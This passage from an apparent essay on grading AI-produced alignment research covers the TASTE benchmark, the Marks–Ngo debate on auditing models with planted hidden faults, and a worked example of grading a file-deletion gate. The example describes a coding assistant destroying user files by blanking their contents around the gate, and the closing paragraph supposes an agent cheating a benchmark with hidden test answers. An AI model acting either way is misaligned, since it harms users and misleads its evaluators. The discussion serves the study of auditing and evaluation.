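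The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time. The other models were not clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to.

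Readers on LessWrong objected that the experts had discussed the proposals while the models had not. One of the researchers agreed in the *TASTE* discussion thread that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might have improved both the experts' and the models' judgement.

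*TASTE* would be a poor target for a model better than the experts. If the experts are right 87% of the time, a perfect judge would match only 87% of their answers and would score lower than a model that had learned to copy their mistakes.

Experts may agree more when the questions are narrower. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a scoring guide for safety papers, with criteria such as whether someone independent has checked the result. In a trial on eight papers, agreement measured by kappa was 0.79. Kappa is

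(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance agreement is 50%, the 77% in *TASTE* corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, and the 53% to 0.06. Navaie's guide is for grading how well a paper documents and tests its claims, but a well-documented paper can still address the wrong problem. Navaie also looked at ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, but it suggests that experts often judge results that nobody else has reproduced.

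### Should alignment research have a number that goes up?

Marks (2025) argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that part of alignment research would benefit from a shared score. Researchers who design network architectures know what counts as progress because they can measure how well a network predicts text. Alignment researchers often can't say exactly what they are trying to achieve. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and everyone depends on the opinions of a few leading figures.

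Marks works at Anthropic on auditing, the search for hidden faults in a model. His team built AI agents that audit models with known faults, and measured how much each tool helped the agents. If an agent finds the fault in 30% of attempts without a tool and 50% with it, others can check that the tool helped. Marks proposes that auditing researchers see their job as building tools that raise this success rate on a standard set of models.

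He adds many reservations. When he wrote, only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits, and he estimates that it took 8 to 12 person-months to make. He also wants tests with faults that arose naturally, because a tool might work only on faults that researchers planted.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. In his view, great science produces new concepts, which nobody can score with measures based on the old ones. Physicists after Galileo, for example, would not have known which number to raise to reach later discoveries. Ngo wants young researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimise a proxy someone else designed. He thinks a bad measure is worse than none, and regards disagreement about what to work on as healthy in a field this confused.

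Marks agrees with Ngo about bad measures, but says he was defending a particular measure and that Ngo had not shown what was wrong with it. He also argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Physicists did this in 1945 when they produced a far bigger explosion per gram than anyone had thought possible.

Fabien Roger, another commenter, thinks most of the difficulty and value lies in building good test models. He expects a useful tool to take auditors from almost no success to almost complete success, so a rise from 50% to 60% matters little to him. Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting, worries that the test models will differ too much from future dangerous systems. Present models are bad at hiding their aims, so questioning them works better now than it may later.

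The later study by Chen and colleagues gives each side some support. The agents' scores rose for every fault, and their methods worked on new tests, so the scores measured something real. But the agents mostly refined techniques that were already popular. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. When the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising, the benchmark scores were as good or better, so agents that follow a score can miss better ideas. Novelty alone is also a poor guide, because in the Petri audits the new method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

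Marks has the better case when researchers are comparing tools with the same purpose, but Ngo's objection is more serious when someone wants to use a score to decide which problems the whole field should study.

### Does Ngo's objection apply to formal goals?

A formal goal also uses a fixed set of concepts, so grading against it can miss the value of a new one. Under seL4's original model, which left out time, a researcher who discovered a defence against timing leaks would have received no credit. The imaginary agent that wanted diamonds had a similar problem when it discovered that atoms have nuclei.

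The objection is weaker if the goal describes what a system must do without saying how. A grader can apply the stop-button rule to an agent built on ideas that don't exist yet, as long as the agent still has a button and the grader can tell whether it has halted. Marks's measure shares this advantage because it counts the faults a tool finds, regardless of how the tool works.

Formal statements have another advantage, which scores usually lack. When people replace one definition with another, they can often prove how the two are related. In Newton's physics, an object of mass *m* and speed *v* has momentum *mv*. In Einstein's, it has momentum

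*mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, the two differ by only about 0.5%. Results proved with the old formula are therefore still good approximations at low speeds, and people can work out how good. By contrast, a PGR of 0.97 on chatbot replies did not allow anyone to calculate the score on code.

But a proof of how two definitions are related does not show which one people should use. If an AI-written report proposes a better definition of deception, graders can't mark it against the old definition and have to validate the new one. Ngo's objection therefore applies to formal goals when a report's main contribution is a new definition, and graders will still depend on experts for those reports.

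### One report, three grades

Suppose an AI system reports a way to stop a coding assistant from destroying users' files without permission. It has trained the assistant to ask first and added a small program, called the gate, that blocks any delete command the user hasn't approved. The formal statement is

for every file *x* and step *t*, D(*x*, *t*) ⇒ A(*x*),

where D(*x*, *t*) means "the assistant's command to delete *x* runs at step *t*" and A(*x*) means "the user has already approved the deletion of *x*". The report includes a machine-checked proof that the gate enforces this.

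Testers give the old and new assistants the same 2,000 tasks. The old one destroys a file without permission in 200 of them, and the new one in 10. The safety score rises from 0.9 to 0.995, so the method closes 95% of the gap to a perfect score. Two experts then read the report. One likes it, but the other expects users to become so tired of the new assistant's requests for permission that they approve them all without reading them.

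| Yardstick | Grade | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | Pass | Ways of destroying a file without the delete command |
| Experiment | 95% of headroom closed | Rare cases that the 2,000 tasks don't include |
| Expert judgement | Divided | Faults that neither expert thinks of |

The first two grades look excellent, but the proof covers every possible run, so the 10 failures need an explanation. The testers find that the assistant replaced the files' contents with blank text. It never used the delete command, so the theorem is correct but the formal statement is too weak. This might have gone unnoticed without the experiment, but the proof also helped, because without it the testers might have accepted 10 failures in 2,000 as ordinary imperfection.

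The graders change D to "a command that removes any of the contents of *x* runs" and ask for a new proof. This time the prover finds a counterexample. A user approves the deletion of a file called "draft", another program gives that name to a different file, and the gate then deletes the wrong one. This requires such exact timing that it never happened in the tests. The testers now know how to produce it deliberately, and the programmers can make the gate check the file itself as well as its name.

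Neither method deals with the second expert's worry. A user who clicks "yes" without reading has still formally approved the deletion, and the testers' simulated users may read every request. But the expert's opinion suggests a new experiment, in which researchers would give real users a mix of sensible and harmful requests and count how many harmful ones they approve. If users approve 30% of the harmful ones, the graders will know that A is a poor substitute for informed consent.

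The example is unusually favourable because programmers can write a small gate that is easy to verify. For a claim about a large network's goals, graders would rarely have a useful proof to compare with the experiment.

### Theories that predict a benchmark score

Experiments and formal statements can still meet when both refer to the same quantity. *Discrepancies are Virtue* does this for weak-to-strong training by defining PGR in terms of expected error, so that mathematicians can study the same ratio that experimenters measure. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the theory concerns which of the teacher's mistakes a student will copy. Let *y* be the list of labels for the training examples. *P*w picks out the part of such a list that the weak model can learn from its main internal features, and *P*s does the same for the strong model. The mistakes the student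 copies then depend on

*P*s(*I* − *P*w)*y*,

where *I* leaves the list unchanged. The expression in brackets removes what the teacher can learn, and *P*s keeps whatever the student can learn from the remainder.

As a simplified example, suppose the part that the teacher cannot learn has two components at right angles, of sizes 3 and 4, and the student can represent only the first. The student then copies only that component, which makes up 9/25, or 36%, of the total squared size.

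A grader could use such a theory to decide where to test a method next. If the theory predicts that a method will fail on code but work on mathematics, a few experiments can check this before anyone pays for a large training run. If the prediction is wrong, the theory's assumptions probably don't fit real networks.

A proved limit could also help catch cheating. Suppose a theorem shows that no method using only the teacher's answers and the student's existing knowledge can exceed a PGR of 0.8 on a certain task, and an agent submits a method that scores 0.97, too far above the limit to be luck. If the theorem is right, the method must have used something else, such as hidden test answers or the results of running the code. The grader would know to look for that other source, even if nobody had thought of the trick before.
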